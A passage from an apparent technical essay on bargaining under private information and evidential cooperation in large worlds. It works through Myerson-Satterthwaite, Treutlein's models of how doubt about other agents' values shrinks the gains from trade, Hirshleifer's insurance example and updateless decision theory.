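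He is less convinced that some disputes cannot be divided. Countries can usually offer something else in return, take turns or settle the matter by chance.

A change to the example shows how private information leads to war. Suppose only country 2 knows whether its army is strong, with a 0.7 chance of winning, or weak, with a 0.3 chance. War is worth 0.6 to a strong country 2 and 0.2 to a weak one. Country 1 thinks there is a 1/4 chance that country 2 is strong and makes one final offer.

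If country 1 offers 0.6, it gets peace and keeps 0.4. If it offers just over 0.2, a weak country 2 accepts, leaving country 1 with almost 0.8, while a strong country 2 fights, leaving country 1 with an expected 0.2. The low offer is worth about 0.65 on average, so country 1 makes it and faces a one in four chance of war. A strong country 2 cannot prevent this just by announcing its strength, because a weak one would make the same announcement.

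No fixed division would ensure peace here either, because a strong country 2 needs at least 0.6 and country 1 expects 0.5 from fighting an opponent of unknown strength. As with the hidden fact about the used car, country 2's strength changes what the deal is worth to both sides.

### Relaxing the conditions

The theorem concerns one buyer and one seller, but competition greatly reduces the problem. Ausubel and colleagues report results for markets where equal numbers of buyers and sellers submit offers and the price balances supply and demand. With m traders on each side, the amount by which each trader misreports their value falls roughly in proportion to 1/m, and the inefficiency in proportion to 1/m². Doubling the number of traders removes about three quarters of the inefficiency. In a large market, a trader's offer rarely affects the price, so exaggerating mainly risks losing a good trade.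 Many people like Paul could trade with many people like Victoria at a going rate, but two factions dividing the future between them have no such market.

#### Shared ownership

The theorem also assumes that one side owns the whole object. In 1987, Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed that efficient trade is possible if the parties start with shares that are equal enough. For two owners whose values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, this means that neither can start with more than about 79 per cent.

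Suppose two people each own half of an object, and the higher bidder buys the other's half at a price based on the average of the two bids. In equilibrium, an owner who values the whole object at v bids 2v/3 + 1/6. An owner with a value of 0.2 expects to sell and bids 0.3, while one with a value of 0.8 expects to buy and bids 0.7. An owner with a value of 0.5 is as likely to buy as to sell and bids exactly 0.5. Owners who expect to sell overstate their values and those who expect to buy understate theirs, but the owner with the higher value still always bids more and gets the object.

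Two factions fighting over a single prize may be able to settle efficiently even if neither knows how much the other values it. To a risk-neutral faction, an even chance of winning is worth as much as owning half of the prize. If both factions know the odds are even, they are in the same position as equal owners, who can reach an efficient settlement as long as they have some way to pay each other. Uncertainty about the odds, as in Fearon's account, is a different problem.

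Tossing a coin first would make matters worse because it would give one faction sole ownership. If that faction valued the property less than the other did, the two would face the original obstacles to a sale.

#### Bargaining power

Loertscher and Marx (2024), in *Bargaining among partners*, distinguish ownership from bargaining power, the weight the bargaining process gives to each side's gains. When the ranges of two agents' possible values overlap, efficiency requires equal bargaining power but not equal ownership. When the ranges do not overlap, ownership does not affect efficiency, but very unequal bargaining power can still prevent trade.

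For example, suppose the seller's value, s, is between 0 and 1, the buyer's is between 1 and 2, and every value in each range is equally likely. If the seller can name a final price, she does best by asking for 1 + s/2. Buyers then refuse a quarter of the time on average, even though both sides could gain from every sale. If the buyer's value were between 2 and 3, she would ask for 2 and every buyer would accept. With a gap that large between the two ranges, efficiency doesn't depend on who owns the good or who has the bargaining power.

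#### Correlated types

Independence matters because correlation between agents' types lets a mediator check their reports. Suppose each of two agents is an ecologist or a welfarist, and each believes with probability 3/4 that the other shares its type. The mediator asks both for their types, then gives each agent $1 if the reports match and takes $3 from each if they do not.

An honest agent wins $1 when the reports match, which happens three quarters of the time, and loses $3 otherwise, so it expects to break even. An agent who lies while the other is honest expects to lose $2, because the reports then match only a quarter of the time. The mediator can raise the stakes until this loss exceeds anything the agent could gain by lying. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in 1988 that an auctioneer can use such bets to learn bidders' values and capture all of the gain.

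Even a weak correlation is enough in theory, but the bets have to be larger. If the belief is 0.51 instead of 0.75, the agent must stand to win $49 or lose $51 for a lie to have the same expected loss of $2. The agents also have to be willing to accept such risks, and the mediator must know their beliefs precisely.

In ECL, correlation between types has the opposite effect. Nobody collects reports or pays out bets, so correlation does not help anyone learn the truth. It only reduces the possible gains from trade, as Treutlein's test for gains implies. If two agents each believed with probability 0.99 that the other shared their type, a mediator could keep them honest with small bets, but in ECL there would be almost nobody with different values to trade with.

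### Proving what one wants

Lying stops being a problem if agents can prove their types. In some cases they will all do so voluntarily. If a strong country could prove its strength, it would want to, and its rivals would conclude that any country refusing inspection was weak.

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, describe a case in which being able to prove its strength may not keep a country out of war. The country has a weak point at one of two sites, and inspectors who assess its army will also learn which site it is. Its rival would not risk a sneak attack without this knowledge, because it would lose more by attacking the wrong site than it would gain by attacking the right one. A strong country may therefore refuse inspection and end up at war. In the earlier example, once country 2 had proved its strength, country 1 would offer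 it only about 0.6, which country 2 could get by fighting. Disclosure would therefore gain country 2 almost nothing and would expose its weak point.

Their solution is for each side to choose a commitment device that reveals its type and carries out the agreed deal only if the other side's device does the same. Otherwise, the device keeps its own side's type secret and punishes the other side. Under this arrangement, country 2 would admit inspectors only if country 1 were already bound to a settlement that ruled out a sneak attack.

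DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any achievable outcome, including any efficient one, that gives every type at least as much as it could get while being punished. Françoise Forges proved a similar theorem in 2013 for agents who can make conditional commitments but cannot prove their types. In her version, the outcome must also give nobody a reason to lie, the requirement that rules out efficiency in the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem.

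Conditional promises can be circular, with each side waiting for the other to go first. DiGiovanni and Clifton address this with computer programs that simulate each other. Each program usually cooperates only if its simulation shows the other cooperating, but with a small probability ε it cooperates without completing the check. This stops the simulations from going on forever, though it leaves each program slightly open to exploitation. If ε is 1 per cent, nobody can gain more than about 2 per cent of the highest possible payoff by switching to a different program.

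An agent that shows its code may also reveal its private information. To prevent this, one paper proposes placing copies of both agents in a secure box, where they can inspect each other and report only what the agents have agreed to share. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents. According to the paper, neither human institutions nor the AI systems of 2023 were transparent enough, or able to commit strongly enough, to use this solution. The result gives sufficient conditions for overcoming hidden information, but few bargainers can meet them.

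### When doubt about the other side helps

*(In)efficiency in private value bargaining with naive players* (Possajennikov and Saran, 2023) shows that the presence of some honest people can make trade harder. In its example, the seller's value is 10 or 70 and the buyer's is 30 or 90, all equally likely. The theorem does not apply, because values in between are impossible. If everyone is strategic, there is an efficient equilibrium in which the low types both offer 30 and the high types both offer 70.

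Now suppose a few sellers honestly ask for what the object is worth to them. A buyer with a value of 30 gains nothing by paying 30, so he might as well offer less and hope to meet an honest seller who asks for 10. But then he no longer trades with strategic sellers who ask for 30, and the efficient equilibrium disappears. In a laboratory test, however, adding honest traders did not reduce efficiency.

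In repeated games, uncertainty about the other player's type can make cooperation possible. If two players know that both are selfish and that they will play a prisoner's dilemma exactly 100 times, they have no reason to cooperate in the last round, and therefore none in round 99 or any earlier round. But in 1982, David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed that selfish players can cooperate if they think there is a small chance that the other player is a cooperative type.

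Suppose that in each round, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. One player either always defects or is committed to tit for tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the opponent's previous move. The other player doesn't know which.

Cooperating throughout earns 300 points against tit for tat, while defecting throughout earns 5 + 99 = 104. Cooperating once and then defecting earns 99 against an opponent who always defects, compared with 100 for defecting throughout. The player risks 1 point for a chance to gain 196, so cooperation is worth trying if the chance that the opponent plays tit for tat is more than about 0.5 per cent. With only ten rounds, that chance would have to be more than about 6 per cent.

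A selfish opponent that understands this has a reason to act as if it were committed to tit for tat. If it defects, it reveals that it is selfish and loses the benefits of future cooperation. Both players may therefore cooperate for most of the game, even if both are selfish. Kreps and his colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that does not depend on the length of the game, so in a long enough game the players cooperate almost all the time.

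A strategic trader in the sealed-offer game gains by taking advantage of honest people, while a selfish player in the repeated dilemma gains by being mistaken for a cooperative one. This requires the other player to see the selfish player's moves in each round. Agents in ECL never see each other's actions, so they cannot build a reputation this way.

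## How fast the gains fall as belief in other types falls

If an agent learns that partners with different values are only half as likely as it had thought, a compromise with them may lose anywhere from slightly more than half its value to nearly all of it, depending on how quickly returns diminish for the agents involved. People can therefore agree about how likely such partners are and still disagree about whether the gains from trade are large or almost zero.

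### The double decrease

An agent that doubts its partner exists will put less effort into trade, because the partner may not be there to return anything and, if it exists and has the same doubts, will return less. Armstrong calls this the "double decrease".

In the earlier example, two agents can each give the other y points by giving up y²/2 of their own. If both certainly exist, each does best to give 1 point, for a net gain of half a point.

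Suppose each agent knows that it exists but thinks the other exists only with probability q. If the plan is for both to give y, each loses y²/2 for certain and receives y with probability q, so it expects to gain qy − y²/2. This is highest when y = q, and the gain is then q²/2, so halving q cuts it to a quarter.

At q = 1/2, agents who kept giving a full point would expect to gain nothing, because each would lose half a point and expect to receive half a point back. Their best response to the doubt is to give half a point instead. Each then loses an eighth of a point and expects to receive a quarter, so it expects to gain an eighth.

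Being unsure whether partners exist reduces an agent's gains more than knowing there are fewer of them. Suppose an agent has ten potential partners, and helping one makes it neither easier nor harder to help another. If all ten exist for certain, the agent gains 5 points. If it knows that only five exist, it gains 2.5. If each of the ten has a 50% chance of existing, the expected number of partners is still five, but the agent gains only 1.25 points because, on average, half of its help goes to agents who don't exist. Even when the agent knows how many partners exist, its gains can fall more than proportionally as that number falls if some actions help several partners at once, since those actions become less worthwhile with fewer partners.

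The same reasoning applies to doubts about what a partner wants or whether it will cooperate. Armstrong points out that an agent may also have trouble trading with its best potential partners, even if it identifies them correctly, because they think its type is rare. It is easier to trade with agents whose values are widely shared, because more of them will help in return.

### Square-root returns

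Treutlein finds the same effect in a model with a large population and two types. Each agent has one unit of resources to divide between the two types' aims. If it spends x units on a type's aims, every agent of that type gets √x points. The types are equally common, but each agent thinks that any other agent shares its type with probability p and has the other type with probability q = 1 − p.

By default, everyone spends everything on their own type's aims. Each other agent then contributes 1 point if it shares the agent's type and nothing otherwise, which is p on average. If everyone instead gives a share s of their resources to the other type's aims, the average contribution is

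p√(1 − s) + q√s

This is highest when s = q²/(p² + q²), where it equals √(p² + q²). Since the two types are in mirror-image positions, the Nash bargaining solution selects this plan. The proportional gain over the default is

√(p² + q²)/p − 1

Halving q from 1/2 to 1/4 cuts the proportional gain by nearly seven eighths, from 41 per cent to 5.4 per cent. Each agent gives away half of its resources when q is 1/2, but only a tenth when q is 1/4. At q = 1/4, agents of its own type contribute about 0.712 on average, compared with 0.75 without trade, and the other type adds about 0.079, for a total of about 0.791.

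This matches the simpler model because an agent gives up almost the same amount in both models. Giving the other type y points takes y² units of resources, which lowers what the agent produces for its own type from 1 to √(1 − y²), a loss of about y²/2 when y is small.

### Logarithmic returns

In Treutlein's other case, each agent has r units of resources, and spending x units on a type's aims produces ln x points. One unit produces zero points, and every doubling after that adds about 0.69. The default is worth p ln r on average. (Strictly, it is p ln(r − 1), because Treutlein's constraint uses up one unit on the other type's aims even when they get zero points. The difference is negligible here.)

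Under the best compromise, each agent spends a fraction p of its resources on its own type's aims and a fraction q on the other's. The average contribution is then

p ln(pr) + q ln(qr) = ln r − H, where H = −p ln p − q ln q

H is the entropy of the agent's belief, a measure of how unsure it is about another agent's type. It is about 0.69 when the types seem equally likely and falls to zero as the agent becomes certain. The proportional gain is

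(ln r − H)/(p ln r) − 1

The table compares the two cases. Its last column shows the limit on the gain for any kind of returns, provided both types are equally able and produce nothing for each other by default. Even if every agent could satisfy both types completely, the average contribution would rise only from p to 1, a gain of q/p.

| Belief in the other type, q | Square root | Logarithmic, r = 100 | Logarithmic, r = 10⁹ | Limit, q/p |
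|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 70% | 93% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 5.4% | 17% | 30% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 0.6% | 3.3% | 9.4% | 11% |

With a billion units, the gain stays close to the limit, and Treutlein describes its fall as roughly linear. Agents with logarithmic returns cut back less sharply. When q is 0.1, they give away a tenth of their resources, while those with square-root returns give away 1.2 per cent.

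Logarithmic trade stops completely when qr falls below 1, because the compromise would then assign less than one unit to the other type's aims. With 100 units, this happens when q falls below 1 per cent. With a billion units, it happens when q falls below one in a billion. (Treutlein's report prints the condition for trade as p ≤ 1/r, but his formulas require q ≥ 1/r.)

The limit agrees with the earlier rule that both types can gain only if p is below b/(b + c), where b is what a compromise gives the other type and c is what it takes from the agent's own. At the default, moving slightly more resources to the other type's aims helps that type r − 1 times as much as it hurts the agent's own, so p must be below (r − 1)/r. Square-root returns have no such cut-off, because the first small amount of resources does so much good per unit that some trade is always worthwhile, although the gain may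 be too small to matter.

### What the percentages hide

As with the ecologists' deal, these percentages depend on where zero is set on the utility scale. If every contribution were worth one point more, whatever the contributing agent did, the gain in the square-root case would fall from 41 to 14 per cent.

We can avoid this problem by measuring the gain in resources. Suppose nobody compromises, but all agents of one type receive more resources to spend on their own aims. The measure is how many times their original resources they would need to be as well off as under the compromise. Treutlein does not consider this measure, but we can calculate it from his formulas.

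| Belief in the other type, q | Square root | Logarithmic, r = 100 | Logarithmic, r = 10⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 25 | 250 million |
| 0.25 | 1.11 | 2.2 | 470 |
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 1.16 | 7 |

The differences between the cases are now much larger. With logarithmic returns and even beliefs, half of all agents produce nothing for a given type by default. To make up for this, the other half would have to produce almost twice as many points, which would require roughly squaring their resources. A compromise can therefore be worth more than any realistic increase in the agents' resources.

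If returns follow the square root and q is 0.1, a compromise benefits an agent only about as much as having 1.2 per cent more resources. An agent that had to use 2 per cent of its resources to work out what the other type wanted would be better off not doing so. With logarithmic returns and a billion units of resources, the same agent could use most of its resources to find out and still gain overall.

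### How the shape of returns sets the speed

Treutlein works out only these two cases, but the square-root calculation extends to any power. Suppose x units of resources produce xᵃ points, with a between 0 and 1. The closer a is to 1, the closer returns are to linear. The best compromise gives the other type (q/p)^(1/(1−a)) units for every unit spent on an agent's own type, and the proportional gain is

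(1 + (q/p)^(1/(1−a)))^(1−a) − 1

For small q, this is about (1 − a)(q/p)^(1/(1−a)). When a is 1/2, the exponent is 2, so halving q cuts the gain to about a quarter, which is the double decrease. When a is 3/4, the exponent is 4, and halving q cuts the gain to about a sixteenth. When a is 1/10, the exponent is about 1.1, and halving q removes slightly more than half of the gain.

| Returns | Exponent | Gain at q = 0.5 | Gain at q = 0.25 | Gain at q = 0.1 |
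|---|---|---|---|---|
| x^0.75 | 4 | 19% | 0.3% | 0.004% |
| x^0.5 | 2 | 41% | 5.4% | 0.6% |
| x^0.25 | 1.33 | 68% | 17% | 4.0% |
| x^0.1 | 1.11 | 87% | 26% | 7.8% |

The double decrease is therefore a special case, and doubt can reduce the gains by much more or much less than it does in the square-root model. If returns are linear, agents gain nothing from splitting resources in this way once q is 1/2 or less.

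Both types have the same kind of returns in these examples, and Treutlein leaves unequal cases for future work. A large population of people like Alice and Bob shows that unequal cases can be worse. Alice's returns are linear, and Bob gets √(2x) points from each person who spends x units on his aims. Suppose there are equal numbers of Alices and Bobs, and each thinks that any other person is of the opposite type with probability q.

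If q is 1/4, an Alice needs each Bob to give three units for every unit that each Alice gives, because she thinks Alices who give outnumber Bobs who give by three to one. The Bobs have to accept this ratio even though they also think the Alices' gifts are unlikely to arrive. Even if the Bobs keep the whole gain, it falls with about the cube of q/p. It is 41 per cent at even beliefs, 1.8 per cent when q is 1/4 and 0.07 per cent when q is 1/10. One type with linear returns is enough to make the fall steeper than a double decrease.

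### Paretotopia

Treutlein relates the logarithmic case to an argument about dividing a sudden increase in wealth. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) expects AI to enormously expand what people can produce, and considers how a thousandfold increase in resources would change the incentive to fight over them. He illustrates this by measuring utility as the logarithm of what each party owns. He calls the region of outcomes in which everyone gains a great deal "Paretotopia".

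Suppose two parties each start with half a unit, and one takes 90 per cent of the total after it grows. If the total grows by 50 per cent, the other party is left with 0.15 units, less than it started with, but if the total grows a thousandfold, it gets 100 units, 200 times what it started with.

The greedy party also has less reason to try when growth is large. After growth of 50 per cent, an equal split raises its utility by about 0.41 and taking 90 per cent raises it by about 0.99. After thousandfold growth, the figures are about 6.9 and 7.5. If a failed grab left the party with only its original half unit, grabbing would be worse than an equal split if the chance of failure exceeded 59 per cent in the first case, but only 8 per cent in the second. Drexler makes the argument with diagrams, and these figures follow from his assumptions. He concludes that once we allow for the risk of conflict,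 each party does best to aim for a division that looks reasonably fair to the others.

His parties know that the others exist and what they want, so his argument does not by itself show how doubt affects trade. As in Treutlein's model, though, the parties care far more about getting a reasonable share than about getting a larger one. An agent with such values loses little by giving away a tenth of what it has, so doing so is worthwhile even if a partner is fairly unlikely to exist.

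A later article, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, suggests that logarithms may understate how quickly returns diminish. On a logarithmic scale, doubling an income of $100,000 a year is worth as much as doubling a windfall of $100 million, but most people on $100,000 would care far more about the first. The article adds that some desires can be fully satisfied and that many people can use the same information at once. Relative status can't be shared in this way, because one person can rise only if another falls, although a vast increase in wealth could at least give everyone a high standard of living. The desire for power over others remains a problem.

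### A rare type can still trade

In the prisoner's dilemma, two types could still trade when they agreed on which was rarer. Treutlein shows how much they gain with square-root returns if types are independent and everyone agrees that three quarters of agents are type 1 and a quarter are type 2.

By default, type 1 expects 0.75 points from each other agent and type 2 expects 0.25. Under the Nash bargaining solution, with each type weighted by how common it is, these rise to about 0.92 and 0.39. Agents of both types spend about 85 per cent of their resources on type 1's aims and 15 per cent on type 2's. Type 2 agents therefore spend most of their resources on type 1's aims, but there are three times as many type 1 agents, and each spends 15 per cent on type 2's aims.

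Type 1 gains 23 per cent here, compared with 5.4 per cent in the correlated case with q at 1/4, although its own beliefs are the same in both. It gains more here because its partners think type 1 is common, and they will give up a lot for its help.

The table extends Treutlein's example to a split of nine to one, using the same bargaining rule.

| Probability of the less likely type | Each type thinks it is the majority: gain for both | Everyone agrees on the split: gain for the common type | Everyone agrees on the split: gain for the rare type |
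|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 5.4% | 23% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 0.6% | 9.7% | 60% |

When everyone agrees on how common each type is, the common type's gain falls roughly in proportion to the size of the rare type. The rare type's proportional gain does not fall, and approaches about 62 per cent as the type becomes rarer, provided the population is large enough to contain many of its members. The double decrease occurs only if each side thinks the other is unlikely, which could happen if agents who decide alike mostly share values. Evidence that most agents in the universe have different values from ours would not by itself be bad news for trade, as long as those agents would estimate the proportions as we do.

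### Which returns do real values have?

The loss from doubt depends on how much an agent values extra resources, which can differ from how much it values extra units of what those resources produce. Armstrong says that agents with values like a total utilitarian's are particularly easy to trade with, because anyone can make more of what they want. An agent that wants as many staples as possible values the millionth as much as the first. But if staples get harder to make as the best materials run out, the agent still has diminishing returns to resources. A partner might need very little effort to make the first few staples, so trade could still be worthwhile despite a good deal of doubt, even though the agent's values are linear in staples.

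Diminishing returns do not help in this way if they apply to the total across the universe, as in the second version of Bob's case. An agent with such values also has to consider whether its partners are likely to exist together. Armstrong notes that a total utilitarian would be indifferent between one certain helper and a small chance of many if the expected number were the same, but that an agent with diminishing returns could value the two very differently. If a hundred helpers together were worth ten times as much as one, a 1 per cent chance of a hundred would be worth a tenth as much as one for certain.

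#### Goods that everyone values

Agents whose returns are linear in resources can gain in other ways. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) argues that two such agents can at most double their value by trading, even if they find a use of resources that both consider nearly perfect. This factor of two is the limit of q/p when the types are equally likely. The gains can be far larger if many agents share a secondary goal.

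In its example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something everyone values a thousandth as much, such as flourishing civilisations. Acting independently, each chooses the simulations. If they all switch, each gives up one galaxy of simulations and gets a million galaxies of the shared good, which together are worth a thousand times as much to them.

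This gain, by contrast, falls only in proportion to the share of others an agent expects to value the shared good and join in, because linear returns give nobody a reason to make a partial contribution. If the agent expects only 1 per cent to join in, the switch still makes things ten times better. At 0.1 per cent it breaks even, and below that it isn't worth making, so trade stops abruptly.

On Forethought's account, the gains for agents who never meet depend on the ratio of correlated agents who share the consensus values to those who share the idiosyncratic ones. An agent whose idiosyncratic aim is to be simulated shares it with almost nobody, so the ratio may be enormous. But if correlated agents also share their idiosyncratic values, the ratio is close to 1, and switching to a consensus good that they value less would leave them worse off. Forethought's researchers disagree about how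 strongly values correlate with decision procedures, and so about how large the gains would be.

#### What to measure

Forethought says it is "massively uncertain" about what people will prefer in the long run. It notes that people's behavior today can be modeled by assuming they spend a fixed share of their budget on each kind of good, whatever the price, which is the pattern logarithmic returns produce. That is some evidence for the more optimistic case, but it comes from people with limited budgets, most of whose wants are far from satisfied. If people with vast resources turn to whatever still seems worth having more of, as Forethought thinks they might, we can infer little about their values from today's spending.

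More direct evidence would come from asking how much an agent's last tenth of resources adds to its own aims, and how much that tenth would add to someone else's aims if it were the first tenth devoted to them. The table gives both as a share of what all the agent's resources would achieve. The last column shows how likely the other type must be for two types in mirror-image positions to gain by exchanging a tenth of their resources.

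| Returns | Lost by giving up the last tenth | Produced for the other type | Belief in the other type needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Square root | 5.1% | 32% | 14% |
| Logarithmic, r = 100 | 2.3% | 50% | 4.4% |
| Logarithmic, r = 10⁹ | 0.5% | 89% | 0.6% |

Someone who sees a 5 per cent chance of having a partner with different values should therefore refuse this exchange if returns follow the square root and accept it if they are logarithmic. With square-root returns, the best exchange at that probability involves only about 0.3 per cent of each agent's resources.

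## Whether agents agree before or after learning their own values

An agent that knows its type will refuse a deal that is bad for that type, even if it would have signed the same deal before finding out. Treutlein's test for gains assumes that agents already know their types, and so does the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem. If agents can agree before they learn their types, some deals that these results rule out become possible.

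### Three moments to judge a deal

Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, compare definitions of efficiency that differ in when agents judge a plan: before anyone knows any type (ex ante), when each agent knows only its own type (interim), or after everyone knows all the types (ex post). At each stage we can either ignore the possibility that agents will lie about their types or take it into account, which makes six definitions.

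Suppose a coin toss will make one of two agents type 1 and the other type 2. Type 1 can give type 2 three units of utility by giving up one, and type 2 can give nothing back. An agent that knows it is type 1 refuses to give, because it would only lose. Before the toss, both agents would sign a contract that requires the gift, because each has an even chance of losing one unit or gaining three, for an expected gain of ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1.

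Agents can also regret a deal that looked good at the interim stage. In the simplest case of the double decrease, an agent gives up an eighth of a point for a 50% chance of receiving half a point, so it expects to gain an eighth. Ex post, it gains three eighths of a point if it has a partner and loses an eighth if it doesn't.

A plan that benefits every agent ex post, whatever their types, also benefits every type at the interim stage. A plan that benefits every type also benefits every agent ex ante, because an agent's ex ante gain is the average of the gains to its possible types. Neither implication holds in reverse, so agents who decide earlier can accept more deals. They also need a more binding contract, because some of them will want to leave once they learn more.

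### Signing before the values are known

Early agreement can also remove the obstacle in the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem. When the seller's and buyer's values are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the best voluntary rules achieve 84 per cent of the full gain. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's rules achieve all of it if both sides agree to them before learning their values.

In this case, their recipe gives the object to whoever reports the higher value. The buyer pays the seller 1/4 + (b² − s²)/2, based on the reported values, whether or not the object changes hands. A buyer with value b who reports r gets the object with probability r, and his report adds r²/2 to his payment. He therefore maximises br − r²/2, which he does by reporting his true value. The seller also does best by reporting truthfully, for the same reason.

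A buyer with value b expects to gain b²/2 − 1/12, and a seller with value s expects to gain (1 − s)²/2 − 1/12. Before they learn their values, each expects to gain 1/12, and together they get the full 1/6. But a buyer who already knows that his value is below about 0.41, or a seller who knows that hers is above about 0.59, expects to lose and would refuse to take part.

The theorem is thus strong evidence about bargainers who already know what they want, but much weaker evidence about those who can settle the rules before they know. Crawford (1985) studies how the timing of commitment interacts with private information in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules*. He begins with arguments like those of the economist Ronald Coase, who held that people who can bargain freely will reach efficient outcomes.

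People who have signed an efficient contract may later all agree to drop it. Holmstrom and Myerson give an example in which everyone would vote against a rule that is efficient given that people can lie about their types. This can happen because interim efficiency means only that no other rule is better for every possible type. The types actually present may all prefer another rule. Holmstrom and Myerson call a rule durable if it can survive such votes, and they prove that some rules are both efficient and durable. A vote to drop the gift contract would not be unanimous, since type 2 would never give it up, but someone still has to enforce the contract against type 1.

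### When the earlier moment adds nothing

In Treutlein's square-root example, the two types are equally common, but when q is 1/4, each agent believes that three quarters of the others share its type. An agent that did not know its own type would think every agent equally likely to be either type. We might therefore expect agreement before agents learn their types to restore the 41 per cent gain they get when they believe others are equally likely to be either type.

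It does not, because an agent that has yet to learn its type still knows that most others will turn out to share it. Suppose type 1 agents give a share s₁ of their resources to type 2's aims, and type 2 agents give a share s₂ to type 1's. Averaged over the two types, the expected contribution from each other agent is

½[p√(1 − s₁) + q√s₁] + ½[p√(1 − s₂) + q√s₂]

Each bracketed term is largest when the share is q²/(p² + q²), which is a tenth here. Agents who know their types choose the same plan, and the gain is 5.4 per cent at both stages. If everyone gave half instead, the average contribution would fall from the default of 0.75 to 0.71.

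The timing of the agreement matters when the types are in unequal positions. Suppose everyone agrees that three quarters of agents are type 1, and that types are independent. In the Nash bargain between agents who knew their types, everyone spent about 85 per cent of their resources on type 1's aims. An agent that did not yet know its type and wanted the highest expected score would have everyone spend 90 per cent, because it would probably turn out to be type 1. Type 1's gain would then rise from 23 to 26 per cent, while type 2's would fall from 55 to 26 per cent. Both types gain either way, so the timing here affects only how they share the gains, whereas in the one-sided gift it determines whether they have a deal.

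### News that destroys insurance

Hirshleifer (1971) showed in *The Private and Social Value of Information* that people can be worse off if they learn something before they can trade. Suppose two farmers face even odds of a wet or dry year. One will harvest 160 bushels of corn in a wet year and 40 in a dry one, and the other will do the reverse. If they agree to split their combined harvest equally, each gets 100 bushels for certain. Without this agreement, a farmer with logarithmic utility, as in Hirshleifer's numerical example, is only as well off as with 80 certain bushels.

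Suppose a forecaster announces the weather before the farmers sign. The farmer who will harvest 160 bushels no longer wants to pool. The forecast has ended the insurance without making either harvest bigger. Each farmer would give up as many as 20 bushels to delay the announcement until after they had signed.

Hirshleifer recognised limits to this result. If the news comes early enough for the farmers to plant a better crop, the larger harvest may make up for the lost insurance. If they have already traded, the news does no harm, and he thought prior trading was the more reasonable assumption about markets.

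Learning its own type can have the same effect on an agent considering a compromise as the forecast. But the reasons for agreeing early differ. The farmers gain because a bushel matters more to whoever has fewer, while the parties to the gift contract gain because type 1's sacrifice produces three times as much as type 1 gives up.

Treutlein assumes that agents in evidential cooperation in large worlds can commit to a compromise, or will never learn enough about their position to want to change the compromise. Without this assumption, civilisations that later discovered that few others could help them might drop out, as the lucky farmer would.

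### Acting on a policy that nobody signed

Some decision theorists would have distant agents act as if they had signed a contract before learning their own values, even though they never had the chance. In updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai developed, an agent finds the policy that is best according to the beliefs it had before observing anything, then does what that policy prescribes for what it has observed. It doesn't revise its beliefs before choosing an action. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister 2011) states this formally, with a set of inputs that the agent might receive and a set of outputs that it might produce in response.

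If we treat an agent's type as one of these inputs, "give if you are type 1" is a better policy than "never give". An updateless agent would therefore make the one-sided gift even if it already knew it was type 1 and would get nothing back.

The argument works only if the other agent is likely to follow the same policy. An agent with this policy gives up one unit half the time, and the other half of the time it receives three units if its partner would have given them. Let c be the amount by which following the policy raises the probability that the partner follows it too. The expected gain is ½(3c − 1), which is positive only if c is more than 1/3. The sceptics' doubts about how closely agents' decisions are linked therefore still apply to updateless agents.

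Treutlein instead judges compromises at the interim stage because it lets him model agents with different beliefs, which he considers an important part of evidential cooperation. He leaves open whether agents should, in principle, take their own type into account.

#### Whose preferences does the policy serve?

Setting aside its values is harder for an agent than setting aside a forecast is for a farmer. The farmers want corn whatever the weather, so each still has preferences when imagining that the forecast never came. But an agent's type includes its values, and without them it has no utility function and no reason to prefer one policy to another. An agent whose values changed during its life could go by its earlier values, but those might give no weight to what either type wants.

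We could give the agent a utility function by averaging over the values it might have had, but that requires comparing units of utility between types. The gift seemed worthwhile because we counted three units for type 2 as more than one unit for type 1. If we divide all of type 2's utilities by six, its preferences stay the same, but the gift is now worth only half a unit to it. Each agent's expected gain from the contract then falls from 1 to −1/4.

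The online essay *Geometric UDT* illustrates the problem using an AI whose designers think people are equally likely to value rainbows or puppies. A universe full of rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and a universe full of puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. The AI can find out which they value within seconds of being switched on. In the example, people also care about what the AI would have done if their values had been different, as much as they care about what it actually does.

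The expected value is then 100 for always making rainbows, 90 for always making puppies, and 95 for making whatever people turn out to value. An updateless AI would therefore fill the universe with rainbows even after learning that people wanted puppies. If the designers had scored a universe of puppies at 110 instead of 90, the AI would always make puppies, so the outcome depends on their choice of scale and not on what the AI learns.

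*Geometric UDT* proposes applying the Nash bargaining solution to the two hypotheses about people's values. The default is what an AI that did update would do. Changing the scales then does not change which policy is chosen. In this example, no policy improves on the default under both hypotheses, so the AI makes whatever people value.

One commenter objected that if people care equally about both cases, the AI should simply make rainbows, because they are easier to produce. The essay's author agreed that this would be right if the even odds described people's preferences. But the odds describe the designers' uncertainty about their true values, and the author wants a policy that serves those values whatever they are. The commenter still has a point, because if people in fact value rainbows in both cases, always making rainbows is worth 200 to them and the bargain only 100. The bargain protects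 people who value puppies but leaves people who value rainbows worse off, and someone who rejects comparisons between types cannot justify this by appealing to a higher expected utility.

A different reason to take the earlier standpoint comes from ethics. Harsanyi, who introduced types, also proposed that people judge social arrangements from behind a "veil of ignorance". *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* explains that this means evaluating an outcome as if one had an equal chance of being each of the individuals in it. Someone who accepts this view will think that type 1 should make the gift. But the view gives a type 1 agent a new reason to agree only if that agent has impartial concern for others.

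### Why new information alone does not create trade

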